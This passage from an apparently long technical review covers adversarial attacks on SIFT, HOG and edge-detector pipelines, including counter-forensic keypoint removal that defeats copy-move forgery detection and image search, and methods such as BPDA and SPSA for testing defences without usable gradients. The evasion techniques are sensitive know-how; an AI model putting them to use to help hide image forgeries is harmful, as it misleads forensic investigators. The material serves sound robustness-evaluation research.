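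In *Counter-forensics of SIFT-based copy-move detection by means of keypoint classification*, Amerini, Barni and colleagues (2013) chose how to remove each keypoint based on the image area around it. Their attack first slightly smooths the area around every keypoint. If a keypoint survives on an edge, the attack applies the minimum-distortion patch. In flat or noisy areas, it pastes in a similar patch that contains no keypoint. In one example, this removed 98% of the keypoints with a PSNR of 37.8 dB in the altered patches. The minimum-distortion patch alone removed 94%, but the PSNR fell to 25.6 dB. The combined attack removed more than 90% of the keypoints in 86% of the 1,338 photographs tested.

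These rates depended on the attacker knowing which SIFT program the investigator used. The attack located keypoints with one common program and removed 91.8% of the keypoints that program detected. Two other programs lost an average of 80% and 75% of their keypoints, but a fourth, which often places its keypoints elsewhere, lost only 9.5%. Switching to the fourth program gave little protection once the attack also targeted its keypoints, which raised its loss to 76.7%.

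A textured region without keypoints looks suspicious, so the same group next forged replacement keypoints. *Removal and injection of keypoints for SIFT-based copy-move counter-forensics* (2013) compares five ways to inject them, including increasing local contrast and reversing the minimum-distortion patch. Average injection rates ranged from 11% to 27.9%. In one photograph, the attack removed all 73 keypoints and injected 35 new ones. SIFT then found 12 matches with the original, but only one linked the same place in both pictures. In a forgery that duplicated a statue, removal cut the matches to two and injection raised them to three, which was still below the detector's threshold.

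In *Forensic Analysis of SIFT Keypoint Removal and Injection*, Costanzo, Amerini and colleagues (2014) built three detectors that look for traces of the attack itself by searching textured regions for missing or oddly distributed keypoints. An attacker can avoid leaving these gaps by keeping the keypoints and changing their descriptors.

### Turning keypoints

An attacker can change a keypoint's orientation by making another peak the highest in its orientation histogram. This rotates the reference frame, so the gradients fall into different parts of the descriptor. Do and colleagues introduced this attack in 2012 in *Enlarging hacker's toolbox*. They trained a classifier to identify which patches would change a keypoint's orientation, and confirmed on a database of 100,000 images that the attack reduced matches.

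In *SIFT Match Removal and Keypoint Preservation Through Dominant Orientation Shift* (2015), Caldelli, Amerini and Costanzo searched a large collection of patches from other photographs for replacements. Each candidate contained one keypoint, with an orientation about 10 degrees, or one histogram bin, away from that of the original keypoint. They chose the candidate most similar to the original patch and blended its borders into the picture.

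In tests on 130 photographs matched against their own copies, about 80% of the keypoints remained, but about 90% of the matches disappeared when the patches were 16 by 16 pixels. The altered patches had a PSNR of about 36 dB, compared with 23.8 dB for the 2012 attack. On ten realistic copy-move forgeries, 5.5% of the matches survived on average. The change in orientation may not explain all the lost matches, because pasting in another patch also changes the gradients SIFT uses to compute the descriptor.

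The orientation attack is a more serious problem for a SIFT-based defence than the removal of keypoints. He and colleagues, who designed SIFT-Graph, observed that keypoints may shift slightly under noise but stay on corners and edges. The orientation attack changes the keypoints' descriptors even though it leaves most keypoints in place.

Keypoint attacks have also worked against a commercial search engine. *Fooling Image Search Engine* (Huang, Liang and Gong, 2018), presented at the security conference DEF CON China, describes attacks on SIFT and on SURF, a related method. The attacks removed keypoints, injected new ones, or surrounded a picture with a frame full of artificial keypoints. The altered pictures evaded Google Image Search, but Huang and colleagues treated the search engine as a black box, so their success does not show that it relied on SIFT.

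### Learned edge detectors

Cosgrove and Yuille (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection*, attacked HED (holistically-nested edge detection), a neural network that learns to find edges from outlines drawn by people. It serves the same purpose as a hand-crafted Sobel or Canny map, and an attacker can compute its gradient in the ordinary way.

They measured accuracy with the F-score, which combines the share of detected edges that are real with the share of real edges that the detector finds. A perfect score is 1. HED scored 0.775 on unaltered photographs. The most effective attack tried to make HED mark edges where there were none and miss those that were there. It took ten gradient steps, and the score fell steadily as the budget grew:

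| Budget per pixel | F-score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.775 |
| 1/255 | 0.728 |
| 4/255 | 0.445 |
| 8/255 | 0.332 |
| 16/255 | 0.312 |

Attackers could make HED draw a pattern they chose. But the attacks usually failed to erase high-contrast edges, such as the outline of an animal's leg. They were better at erasing edges that HED could recognise only from their wider surroundings, such as a faint boundary between a mountain and the sky. This agrees with the arithmetic for Sobel filters. HED may be easier to attack than a Sobel filter because its deeper layers combine information from a large part of the picture. Cosgrove and Yuille found those layers more vulnerable than the first.

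Cosgrove and Yuille also tested whether the altered images fooled ImageNet classifiers that were not used in the attack. At 16/255, an attack designed to make HED detect edges everywhere reduced VGG16's accuracy from 71.3% to 14.3%. That drop is not surprising, because HED is built from VGG16, but ResNet50, which has a different design, also fell from 75.6% to 35.0%. When they randomly shuffled the pixels of a similar perturbation, ResNet50 still scored 71.4%, so the damage came from the perturbation's pattern and not just its size.

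They found no transfer in the other direction. Pictures made to attack ResNet18, another classifier, did not change HED's F-score. Testing an edge-based defence only with examples made for a pixel classifier could therefore give a reassuring result, even though a direct attack on the edges would succeed.

Relying more on shape made a classifier safer against one attack on edges but less safe against another. Cosgrove and Yuille compared an ordinary ResNet50 with one that had also trained on pictures with altered textures, which makes a network rely more on shape. Under the attack that added edges everywhere, the shape-based network scored 48.8% and the ordinary one 35.0%. Under an attack that made HED's output as wrong as possible, the shape-based network scored 41.0% and the ordinary one 46.2%.

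### Perturbations transferred to HOG

To test HOG, Hsain and colleagues trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with FGSM and ten-step PGD. They then computed HOG features from the altered images and gave them to classifiers trained only on HOG features from unaltered images.

They tested four classical methods and a small neural network. A nearest-neighbour classifier picks the most common label among the three most similar training images. A decision tree applies a series of tests to single feature values. A linear support vector machine (SVM) separates the classes with weighted sums, and a kernel SVM allows curved boundaries. Across eight set-ups, they varied the HOG cell size, the number of direction bins, the size of the normalisation blocks and the attacker's budget.

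At 4/255, FGSM reduced the accuracy of the classical methods by 16.6% to 59.1% in relative terms. Hsain and colleagues also tested AlexNet, an older neural network that takes pixels as input, on the same altered pictures. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 77%, a relative drop of 14.4%. The damage was much greater at 8/255, where the kernel SVM's accuracy fell from 74.3% to 13.2%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. They conclude that HOG provides no inherent protection.

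The size of these drops is less certain than the conclusion suggests, because Hsain and colleagues appear to have measured accuracy on the classifiers' training images. They attacked the full training set and fitted the classifiers to the same images. While choosing settings, they also measured accuracy by cross-validation, which tests a classifier on images left out of its training. The table compares the cross-validation figures with the main results at 4/255, for HOG with 8-by-8-pixel cells, six direction bins and each cell normalised separately.

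| Classifier | Left-out images, unaltered | Training images, unaltered | Training images, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% |
| Linear SVM | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% |
| Kernel SVM | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% |

The kernel SVM seems to have memorised many of its training images. Under attack, its accuracy fell to about its level on new, unaltered pictures, so much of the drop may be a loss of memorised answers. The nearest-neighbour classifier has a particular advantage on training images, because each image's closest match is itself. Its accuracy under attack was still higher than on new, unaltered pictures.

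HOG did not filter out the perturbations, even though they were not designed to change HOG features. The linear SVM gives the clearest evidence. Its accuracy fell from 42.0% to 27.4%, a relative drop of about 35%, which is more than twice AlexNet's. Memorisation cannot explain much of this drop, because the SVM did about equally well on training and held-out images. At 8/255, its accuracy was 17.7%.

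FGSM did more damage than PGD in all 32 combinations of classical classifier and set-up, and in all eight tests of the small neural network. Against VGG16 itself, PGD was the stronger attack, as usual, with accuracy near 1% compared with 18% under FGSM. Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD's repeated steps exploit details of VGG16 that are lost when HOG features are computed, while FGSM disturbs edges more directly. But AlexNet, which uses no HOG features, also did worse under FGSM, at 77% compared with 83% under PGD. The reversal may therefore have more to do with transfer between models than with HOG. FGSM also changes almost every pixel by the maximum allowed, whereas PGD can change many pixels by less.

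Block size affected HOG's robustness most, while cell size and the number of direction bins had almost no correlation with it. When Hsain and colleagues normalised cells in blocks of 3 by 3 instead of separately, the relative drop under FGSM shrank from 44.1% to 16.6% for nearest neighbours and from 58.3% to 30.7% for the kernel SVM, but grew from 41% to 51% for the decision tree. They suggest that larger blocks average out some of the perturbation. The larger blocks also produce 1,944 numbers per picture instead of 384, which may make memorisation easier, so the improvement might not carry over to new pictures.

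Hsain and colleagues used one dataset and one source network, and did not repeat their runs with different random seeds. The small neural network's accuracy on unaltered pictures was 48.5% in one run and 42.0% in another with the same HOG settings, so small differences between set-ups mean little. They also report an average cosine similarity of 0.83 between original and altered pictures at a perturbation size of 8/255 (1 means the same direction), but a change that small to an ordinary photograph should give a value above 0.99. If the real perturbations were larger than stated, the study overstates how much damage a small change does.

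They also did not attack HOG directly. An attacker who knew the classifier used HOG could choose changes that move gradients from one direction bin to another, and would probably reduce its accuracy more than these transferred examples did. Hsain and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Mohammed and colleagues directly attacked HOG-based classifiers of orthopaedic disease and found them substantially vulnerable.

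### From altered features to wrong labels

An attack can change features without changing the decision that depends on them. In the first test by Do and colleagues, the retrieval system still found its pictures after an attack had deleted 84% of their keypoints, because enough of the replacement keypoints matched. The copy-move detector was more fragile because it needed four matches, and a small copied region may have only a few more than that. A classifier could resemble either system, depending on how it combines the features.

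An attack's success against a retrieval system also does not establish its success rate against a classifier. Liu, Zhao and Larson (2019), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Queries?*, note that the early SIFT attacks aimed to stop a system from finding copies or near-copies of a picture. Finding other pictures of the same subject is a different problem, and closer to classification. An attacked photograph of a dog may no longer match its original but still contain many features typical of dogs.

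An attacker can also change the predicted label without changing the features much. If a classifier relies heavily on a few entries in a descriptor, small changes to those entries may be enough, even though nearly all the keypoints survive and the edge map looks the same to a person. Counting the surviving keypoints or edge pixels would not reveal such an attack. To test a classifier built on these features, an attacker has to try to change the label itself, working back through the feature extractor to find which pixels to change.

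## What happens to the gradient when it must pass through an edge detector or SIFT?

A gradient attack works back through a feature extractor by the chain rule. If z = g(x) stands for the features, the attacker needs

∇ₓL = Jᵀ ∇_z L

Here ∇_z L describes how the loss changes with each feature, and the Jacobian J describes how each feature changes with each pixel. An extractor works in stages, so J is a product with one factor per stage. Libraries such as PyTorch compute it by automatic differentiation, recording the operations they perform on the image and then multiplying the derivatives in reverse order. If one stage has a derivative of zero, the whole product is zero.

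### Edge detectors

The gradient passes easily through the early stages of an edge detector. Conversion to grey, blurring and the Sobel filters all compute weighted sums of pixels, so their derivatives are the weights. An attacker can treat a Sobel filter as a convolutional layer with fixed weights.

The edge strength, √(Gx² + Gy²), has a usable derivative almost everywhere. Its derivative with respect to Gx is Gx divided by the strength, which becomes 0/0 where the image is perfectly flat. Kornia, an open-source computer vision library for PyTorch, adds one millionth under the root to make the derivative there zero instead of undefined. Edge strength is at its minimum in a flat area, and a change in either direction raises it, so the derivative gives no direction to follow. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, which makes flat areas slightly uneven and avoids this problem.

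Canny's later stages make yes-or-no decisions. For non-maximum suppression, Kornia and OpenCV, another widely used library, round the direction of the image gradient to the nearest 45 degrees before comparing neighbours. The backpropagated gradient passes through a pixel that is stronger than the neighbours it is compared with. Other pixels are set to zero and pass nothing back. If two adjacent pixels have strengths of 0.50 and 0.49, the output is 0.50 and 0, and the derivative does not reflect that a change of just over 0.01 would move the edge by one pixel.

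The two thresholds then turn strengths into labels. Each label is a step function of strength, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where it doesn't exist. Edge tracking repeats further comparisons until the map stops changing, which can make a jump in the output very large. If a faint outline consists of 200 weak pixels connected to a single strong one, an attacker can erase the whole outline by pushing that pixel's strength just below the upper threshold, yet the computed gradient is zero both before and after.

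Kornia's Canny function returns two outputs, the edge strength after thinning and the final edge map. According to Kornia's *Edge detection*, only the first is differentiable.

### Why PGD stalls at a threshold

A single pixel of an edge map is enough to show the problem. Suppose a detector sets e = 1 where the Sobel response r exceeds 0.2, and e = 0 elsewhere. At one place the response is 0.15, so e = 0. Let the classifier's score be s = 1 − 2e, with a positive score for the correct label. The score is now 1, and the attacker wants to make it negative. For a pixel xᵢ with Sobel weight kᵢ, the chain rule gives

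ds/dxᵢ = (ds/de) · (de/dr) · (dr/dxᵢ) = (−2) · 0 · kᵢ = 0

PGD changes each pixel by α times the sign of the gradient, so a pixel with zero gradient doesn't change. If the gradient is zero at every pixel, the image is still the same after a hundred steps, and the experimenter counts the classifier as robust on that image.

The attacker could have succeeded by changing pixels by 2/255, a quarter of an 8/255 budget. Brightening the three pixels on the right of the Sobel grid by 2/255 and darkening the three on the left by the same amount raises the response by 8 × 2/255, or about 0.063, to 0.213. Then e becomes 1 and the score falls to −1.

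The zero derivative is correct, since an infinitesimal change has no effect. But the budget allows much larger changes, and the derivative contains no information about a jump further away.

If PGD starts by moving each pixel by a random amount of up to 8/255, the response in this example crosses the 0.2 threshold by chance about 22% of the time. If the label changed only when the responses at ten such places, with no pixels in common, all crossed at once, the chance would be about one in four million. An attack with a usable gradient could push all ten toward the threshold at the same time.

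### HOG and SIFT descriptors

HOG and the SIFT descriptor are easier to differentiate than an edge map because they add up image gradient strengths instead of comparing them with a threshold. The total in each direction bin therefore changes smoothly with those strengths.

The way a program assigns each pixel's vote, its gradient strength, to SIFT's eight bins determines whether the histogram also changes smoothly with the direction of the image gradient. The bins are 45 degrees apart. If each vote goes entirely to the nearest bin, a gradient at 30 degrees counts fully towards the 45-degree bin. Turning it by one degree changes nothing, and the vote jumps to the 0-degree bin only when the direction crosses 22.5 degrees. Kornia's SIFT code instead splits the vote between the two nearest bins. A gradient at 30 degrees then gives a third of its strength to the 0-degree bin and two thirds to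 the 45-degree bin. Each further degree towards 45 moves another 2.2% of the strength to the 45-degree bin, so the derivative with respect to direction is nonzero and has the correct sign.

The steps after binning cause smaller problems. SIFT caps each entry at 0.2, so an entry above the cap doesn't respond to small changes, except through the rescaling. Kornia's *Descriptors* mentions that OpenCV's SIFT function rounds the finished descriptor to whole numbers. If an attacker differentiates the rounding step exactly, the derivative is zero almost everywhere.

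By default, Kornia computes RootSIFT, a variant of SIFT that rescales the entries to add up to 1 and takes the square root of each. The square root function is steep near zero. Its slope is about 6 for an entry of average size, 1/128, but can approach 50,000 for an entry near zero with the constants in Kornia's code. Such entries can dominate the gradient, even though the slope falls quickly as they grow.

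### Keypoints

A smooth descriptor gives a useful gradient only while its keypoint stays in place. SIFT's blurred copies and difference images are weighted sums, which can be differentiated, but it selects keypoints with yes-or-no tests that compare each point with 26 neighbours and check for contrast and straight edges. An ordinary derivative holds the list of keypoints fixed, so it measures how an existing keypoint's descriptor would change, but not whether a keypoint is about to disappear or a new one is about to form.

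SIFT's orientation step fits a curve to the highest peak of the histogram. The resulting angle changes smoothly with the image until another peak becomes the highest, and then it jumps. Kornia's *Local affine frames (LAF)* warns that when two peaks are almost tied, rounding differences on a graphics card can change which one is chosen between runs on the same image.

The forensic attacks on SIFT removed, created and reoriented keypoints without differentiating the whole system. PGD on the descriptors alone would cause these changes only by chance.

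SIFT-Graph adds another discrete choice when it links each keypoint to its five nearest neighbours. If a keypoint moves slightly, the links can change, but the graph network's derivative doesn't include this effect.

### Features beside the pixels

When features replace the pixels, a missing gradient is hard to overlook, because the attack leaves the image unchanged or the program stops with an error. When the classifier receives both, the mistake is much less visible. The full gradient has two parts:

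∇ₓL = ∂L/∂x + Jᵀ ∂L/∂z

The first part of the gradient runs directly through the pixels, and the second runs through the features z. If the feature code is outside the automatic-differentiation system, PyTorch treats z as a constant and returns only the first part. This gradient looks normal and following it lowers accuracy somewhat, so the experimenter has little reason to suspect that the attack omits the path through the features.

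This can easily happen with SIFT, since the common implementations don't run in PyTorch. For example, a copy of the image-matching program LightGlue on Hugging Face passes images to OpenCV's SIFT as NumPy arrays, which PyTorch doesn't track. Speed is a good reason to use OpenCV's SIFT. According to Kornia's *Local features (detector and descriptor together)*, a matching pipeline on an Apple M1 processor ran 8 to 14 times faster with it than with Kornia's differentiable versions.

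The earlier linear model shows how an attack that ignores the added feature can backfire. Its three pixels had the weights w = (2, 1, −1), and the added feature was the third pixel minus the first. If training gives this feature a weight of 3, the total weights on the pixels are (−1, 1, 2). An attacker who knows the total weights can lower the score by 4ε. An attacker who knows only w darkens the first two pixels and brightens the third. This lowers the pixel branch's contribution by 4ε but raises the feature's contribution by 6ε, so the score rises by 2ε and the classifier becomes more confident in the correct label.

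An edge map in a fourth channel, as in Borji's design, can cause the same problem even when all the code is in PyTorch, because Canny's comparisons pass no gradient back to the pixels. If the defender also uses this incomplete gradient to generate examples for adversarial training, the network learns to resist attacks that ignore the features, and a test with the same gradient will not show whether it resists attacks that take them into account.

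It is even worse to compute the features once, from the unaltered image, and keep them fixed during both the attack and the test. The classifier then receives altered pixels with clean features, a combination that no real picture would produce, so the test measures the accuracy of a different system.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Researchers call it gradient masking when a model lacks useful gradients for an attacker. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term obfuscated gradients for the case in which the design of a defence makes this unavoidable. They contrast it with networks that learn misleading gradients during training, and distinguish three kinds:

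- **Shattered gradients** are nonexistent or incorrect. Non-differentiable operations and numerical instability both cause them. A defence can also shatter gradients with differentiable operations, if following the gradient doesn't lead to a high loss overall.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from randomness in the network or in a transformation of the input. An attacker who uses a single random draw estimates the true gradient badly.
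- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** typically come from defences that run a network many times, feeding each output back in as the next input. The chain rule multiplies one factor per run. A hundred factors of 0.9 shrink a gradient to 0.00003 of its size, and a hundred factors of 1.1 enlarge it almost 14,000 times.

Edge maps and SIFT produce shattered gradients. Canny's edge map has no usable gradient. SIFT's gradient can cover the descriptors but leave out the keypoints. Numerical instability adds to the problem on low-contrast patches. If a program stores gradients as 16-bit numbers, Kornia's orientation step can return infinite or undefined values on these patches, because the largest number that fits is 65,504.

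The only randomness in either method comes from the rounding differences on graphics cards. Edge tracking is iterative, but its derivative is already zero at the first comparison, so repetition can't shrink it further. Plain Sobel responses don't obfuscate the gradient in any of these ways.

### The adversarial examples remain

Whether an image is an adversarial example depends on the label the system returns, not on the system's gradient. Suppose we change a vulnerable network to return only its label, without the scores. The gradient of its output is now zero almost everywhere, so PGD stalls on every image. But the network still gives each image the same label as before, so every adversarial example for the original network still works.

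*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) also notes that masking in general can make gradient-based attacks fail without reducing the set of harmful perturbations. An attacker who knows about the defence can often recover a gradient by querying the model or using a different loss. For a preprocessor such as Canny, the attacker can run the real detector forwards and substitute a smooth function when computing the gradient, a method known as BPDA.

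In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one machine learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks, designed to get round the obfuscation, defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

A defence with a zero gradient can still be robust. Rounding MNIST digits to black and white has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, yet it gave considerable robustness even when Chen and colleagues attacked it through a smooth approximation. A preprocessor can both hide the gradient and remove some adversarial examples, and a standard PGD test can't separate these effects.

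### Differentiable versions and their gaps

Much of the obstacle comes from how the feature code is written. Mahendran and Vedaldi rebuilt HOG and dense SIFT as convolutional networks in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014). Each step, from binning gradients to normalising blocks, has a counterpart in a neural network. Standard network components and one unusual addition gave close approximations. They modified some components to build exact versions, whose results were "numerically indistinguishable" from those of the reference library VLFeat, according to their follow-up, *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015).

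Mahendran and Vedaldi wanted to reconstruct pictures from their features by adjusting the pixels until the features matched a target. An attacker who wants to produce particular features has almost the same problem, but must also keep the change to the picture within the budget. The reconstruction method needed only derivatives, which these networks supplied. However, they used dense SIFT, which computes descriptors on a regular grid instead of at keypoints, so they avoided keypoint detection, the hardest part of SIFT to differentiate.

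Gradient methods can't invert some features, such as local binary patterns. These compare each pixel with its neighbours and keep only the yes-or-no results, so the derivative that gradient methods need is missing. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) instead trains a network to turn features back into pictures, and does so for local binary patterns, HOG and keypoint-based SIFT. This works because the features still hold enough information about the picture.

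Ready-made differentiable versions now exist too. Kornia describes its feature tools as "all as differentiable PyTorch modules", but its documentation shows that this covers only some of what they compute:

| Kornia component | Carries a gradient | Carries none |
|---|---|---|
| Canny | Edge strength after thinning | Final edge map |
| SIFT descriptor | Content of a patch that the user supplies | Keypoint detection, which it doesn't perform |
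| Multi-resolution detector | Strength of each keypoint's response | Position and size of the keypoint |
| Scale-space detector, default settings | Strength, position and size | Which points become keypoints |

The difference between the two detectors comes from how they locate a keypoint. According to Kornia's *Detectors*, the multi-resolution detector places it on a whole pixel, while the scale-space detector refines the position with a fitted curve whose peak moves smoothly. Kornia also provides a soft-argmax, which averages the positions in a small window and gives more weight to those with a stronger response. Both refinements begin after the program has picked a local maximum, so they make the keypoint's position differentiable but not the decision to have a keypoint there.

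Even when a gradient exists, it may be poor. In the code for a network that estimates orientation, Kornia's developers warn that gradients through the patch-sampling step are "very noisy" and made training unstable, so the code treats the patch's average brightness and contrast as constants when computing gradients. This is sensible for training, but an attacker who uses the module gets a gradient that omits the effects of changes in average brightness and contrast.

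Kornia's SIFT also differs from Lowe's. Its ready-made versions skip the tests for contrast and straight edges and assign only one orientation per keypoint, so they can select different keypoints than OpenCV's SIFT does. As the forensic experiments showed, an attack on one SIFT program may have little effect on another. An attacker can use Kornia's gradient to search for image changes that fool a classifier that relies on OpenCV's SIFT, but must run each altered image through that classifier to see whether the label changes.

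## How is robustness tested when the preprocessing has no usable gradient?

When a preprocessor such as Canny blocks the gradient, an experimenter can supply a substitute gradient or use an attack that doesn't need gradients. A careful evaluation does both, because the two approaches can fail for different reasons.

### A substitute for the missing gradient

Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for steps that have no useful derivative. The attacker chooses a smooth stand-in, q, whose output resembles that of the real preprocessor g. Each round of the attack then goes as follows:

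1. Run the real system forwards: compute z = g(x), give z to the classifier and record the label and the loss.
2. Work back through the classifier in the usual way to get ∇_z L, the gradient at the features it actually received.
3. Work back through q instead of g, which gives the approximate image gradient J_qᵀ ∇_z L, where J_q is the Jacobian of q at x.
4. Take a PGD step in that direction and start again with the new image.

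The stand-in affects only where the attack searches. The real system labels every candidate, so any that succeeds is a genuine adversarial example. Because the stand-in's gradient is approximate, BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with an exact gradient.

Athalye and colleagues found that using q in both directions, though simpler, was many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another. One likely reason is that the stand-in's errors then reach the classifier. Suppose a classifier changes its label when it counts more than ten edge pixels. An image has 100 pixels with a Sobel response of 0.1, below the detector's threshold of 0.2, so the real detector finds no edges there. A smooth version might output 0.12 at each pixel, for a total of 12. The attacker's copy would then mislabel the unaltered image, and the attack would stop without changing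 anything.

Many preprocessors, such as denoising filters, return a picture close to the original, so g(x) ≈ x. The stand-in can then be the identity function, q(x) = x, and the approximation becomes

∇ₓ L(f(g(x))) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z)), evaluated at z = g(x)

The attacker preprocesses the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the processed version and uses it to alter the original. *advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019) provides a wrapper that does this in one line of code. The wrapper leaves the preprocessor's forward pass unchanged and uses any function or derivative the user supplies for the backward pass.

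### A smooth version of Canny

The identity function approximates an edge detector poorly. Suppose a new edge at some position would raise the loss. An attack using the identity function would brighten the image pixel at that position, but both Sobel grids have a weight of zero at their centre, so this doesn't change the edge strength there. The attacker needs to change the pixels on either side, and the identity function gives no information about them.

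Sun and colleagues therefore replaced Canny's non-differentiable operations with differentiable approximations for BPDA. They attacked each system as a whole, including the image generator in EdgeGANRob. Only Canny's yes-or-no decisions need approximating, because its blur and Sobel filters are already differentiable. A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, can replace a threshold. For non-maximum suppression and edge tracking, an attacker can keep the real detector's choice of surviving pixels and pass the gradient through those. This simple method misses changes that would make a different pixel survive. Soft comparisons, which give each competing pixel a partial weight, can account for some of these changes.

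Sun and colleagues' attack made Canny's edge maps noisy and reduced a Canny-based classifier's accuracy on Fashion MNIST from 88% to 40%, so their stand-in clearly provides a useful gradient. A better stand-in might reduce accuracy further.

Borji trained a network on pairs of images and their Canny edge maps, then used it in place of Canny to craft adversarial images. When these images went through the real Canny detector, the classifier still labelled most of them correctly. Borji attributes this to Canny's binary output. However, the attack appears to have used the substitute for both the forward and backward passes, and the real detector only on the finished images. It might have worked better with the real detector on the forward pass and the substitute only on the backward pass.

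### One edge pixel, step by step

The edge pixel that made PGD stall shows how BPDA works. Its Sobel response r is 0.15. If r exceeds 0.2, e changes from 0 to 1 and the score s = 1 − 2e turns negative, which means a wrong label. As a stand-in for the threshold, the attacker uses the sigmoid

q(r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − 0.2)/0.05))

Its slope is q(1 − q)/0.05. At r = 0.15, q is 0.269 and the slope is 3.93, so for a pixel with Sobel weight kᵢ the chain rule now gives

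ds/dxᵢ ≈ (−2) · 3.93 · kᵢ = −7.9kᵢ

To lower the score, the attacker brightens the three pixels on the right of the Sobel grid and darkens the three on the left. PGD could not find this change. A step of 1/255 raises the response by 0.031.

| | Response r | Real edge e | Real score s | Slope of stand-in | Approximate gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.150 | 0 | 1 | 3.93 | −7.9kᵢ |
| After one step | 0.181 | 0 | 1 | 4.83 | −9.7kᵢ |
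| After two steps | 0.213 | 1 | −1 | | |

The first step doesn't change the real score, but the stand-in still gives a direction for the second step, which changes the label. No pixel has moved by more than 2/255.

The attacker chooses the width of the sigmoid, which is 0.05 here. A narrower sigmoid approximates the threshold more closely, but its slope is almost zero further from the threshold. With a width of 0.001, the slope at r = 0.05 is too small for a 32-bit number and rounds to zero, so the attacker again has no usable gradient. With a width of 0.5, the slope at a strong edge with r = 2.0 is still about a tenth of the slope at r = 0.15, so edges that the attacker cannot erase influence the direction of each step. A thorough test therefore includes several widths.

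### Attacks that only query the system

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) estimates the gradient from the system's outputs. The attacker draws a pattern v that assigns +1 or −1 to each pixel value at random, measures the loss on both sides of the image, and averages over many patterns:

∇ₓL ≈ average of v · [L(x + cv) − L(x − cv)] / 2c

When the preprocessor has thresholds, the gradient estimate depends heavily on the probe size c. For the edge pixel above, probes of 1/255 cannot raise the response from 0.15 to 0.2, so the estimate is zero, as is the exact derivative. At 2/255, about 3% of the pairs contain a probe that crosses the threshold, and at 8/255 about 78% do.

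Sun and colleagues checked their BPDA results with SPSA. SPSA defeated an ordinary network, but the edge-based systems were more accurate under it than adversarially trained networks. This is weaker evidence than their BPDA test, because thresholds in the edge detector can also give SPSA a poor gradient estimate.

SPSA is a score-based attack, so it needs the classifier's confidence in each label, while decision-based attacks need only the predicted label. For example, the Boundary Attack starts with a misclassified image and moves it along the classifier's decision boundary towards the original, rejecting steps that would restore the correct label. Carlini and colleagues note that its perturbations are often about as small as those of the best white-box attacks. However, black-box attacks such as this one can take longer. On CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 8/255, they expect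 white-box attacks to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, whereas black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries.

Sampling a wider region can also help when a gradient exists but is misleading. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its designers had reported 13.1% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and 50.0% with adversarial training. The loss was nearly flat around each image but jumped after tiny changes. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradients of 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image at every step, and accuracy fell to 0% and 0.16% respectively. The same averaging would not help with a thresholded edge map, because all of those gradients would be zero. For edge maps, the attacker has to compare losses,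 as SPSA does, or use BPDA.

A transfer attack avoids the need for the preprocessor's gradient by creating adversarial images on a substitute model and testing them on the target. Carlini and colleagues recommend making the substitute as similar as possible to the target, training it on the same data, and creating images that fool several substitutes at once. For an edge-based classifier, a network trained on smooth edge maps should be a better substitute than one trained on pixels. But Tramèr and colleagues found that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so these attacks usually cannot refute a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%.

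Defenders have also begun to target query attacks. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes altering the scores so that they consistently point an attacker in the wrong direction. Averaging more queries removes random noise but not this constant bias. However, *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) reports that adaptive query attacks, which have been little studied, can bypass even leading defences that alter a model's outputs. A white-box tester can avoid the misleading scores by reading the originals before the defence alters them.

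### Random preprocessors

Some preprocessors crop, rescale or distort the image at random, so a change that works for one draw may fail on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over n draws r₁, …, rₙ:

∇ₓ E[L] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓ L(f(g_rᵢ(x)))

If the preprocessor is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker uses BPDA for each random draw. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to fix the randomness first. If the attack fails even against one known draw, it is probably faulty.

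Randomness can also make it hard to define a successful attack. Tramèr and colleagues examined one random classifier that mislabelled unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could succeed by submitting the same picture repeatedly. *Auto-ART* (2026), which combines a literature review with an automated testing tool, describes a more recent example, a dispute over diffusion purification, which cleans each picture with an image generator before classification. Kassis and colleagues argue that earlier tests overstated this defence's robustness because they used faulty gradients and ran the random cleaning step only once per image.

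### Warning signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a defence is hiding its gradient:

- **One-step attacks beat iterative ones.** An iterative white-box attack should do at least as well as a single step. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck at a local optimum.
- **Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks.** A white-box attacker has all the information of a black-box attacker and more, so the extra information must be misleading the attack.
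- **Unlimited attacks don't always succeed.** With no budget, an attacker can replace the picture entirely. Carlini and colleagues point out that a budget of 0.5 per pixel is already enough to turn any image solid grey, after which no classifier can do better than guess.
- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.** If trying 100,000 random points within the budget works, a directed search should have worked too.
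- **A larger budget doesn't increase success.** Every change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one.

These signs apply only to attacks computed on the system itself. Hsain and colleagues found that FGSM was more effective than PGD in their HOG tests, but this doesn't indicate masking because they transferred both attacks from another network.

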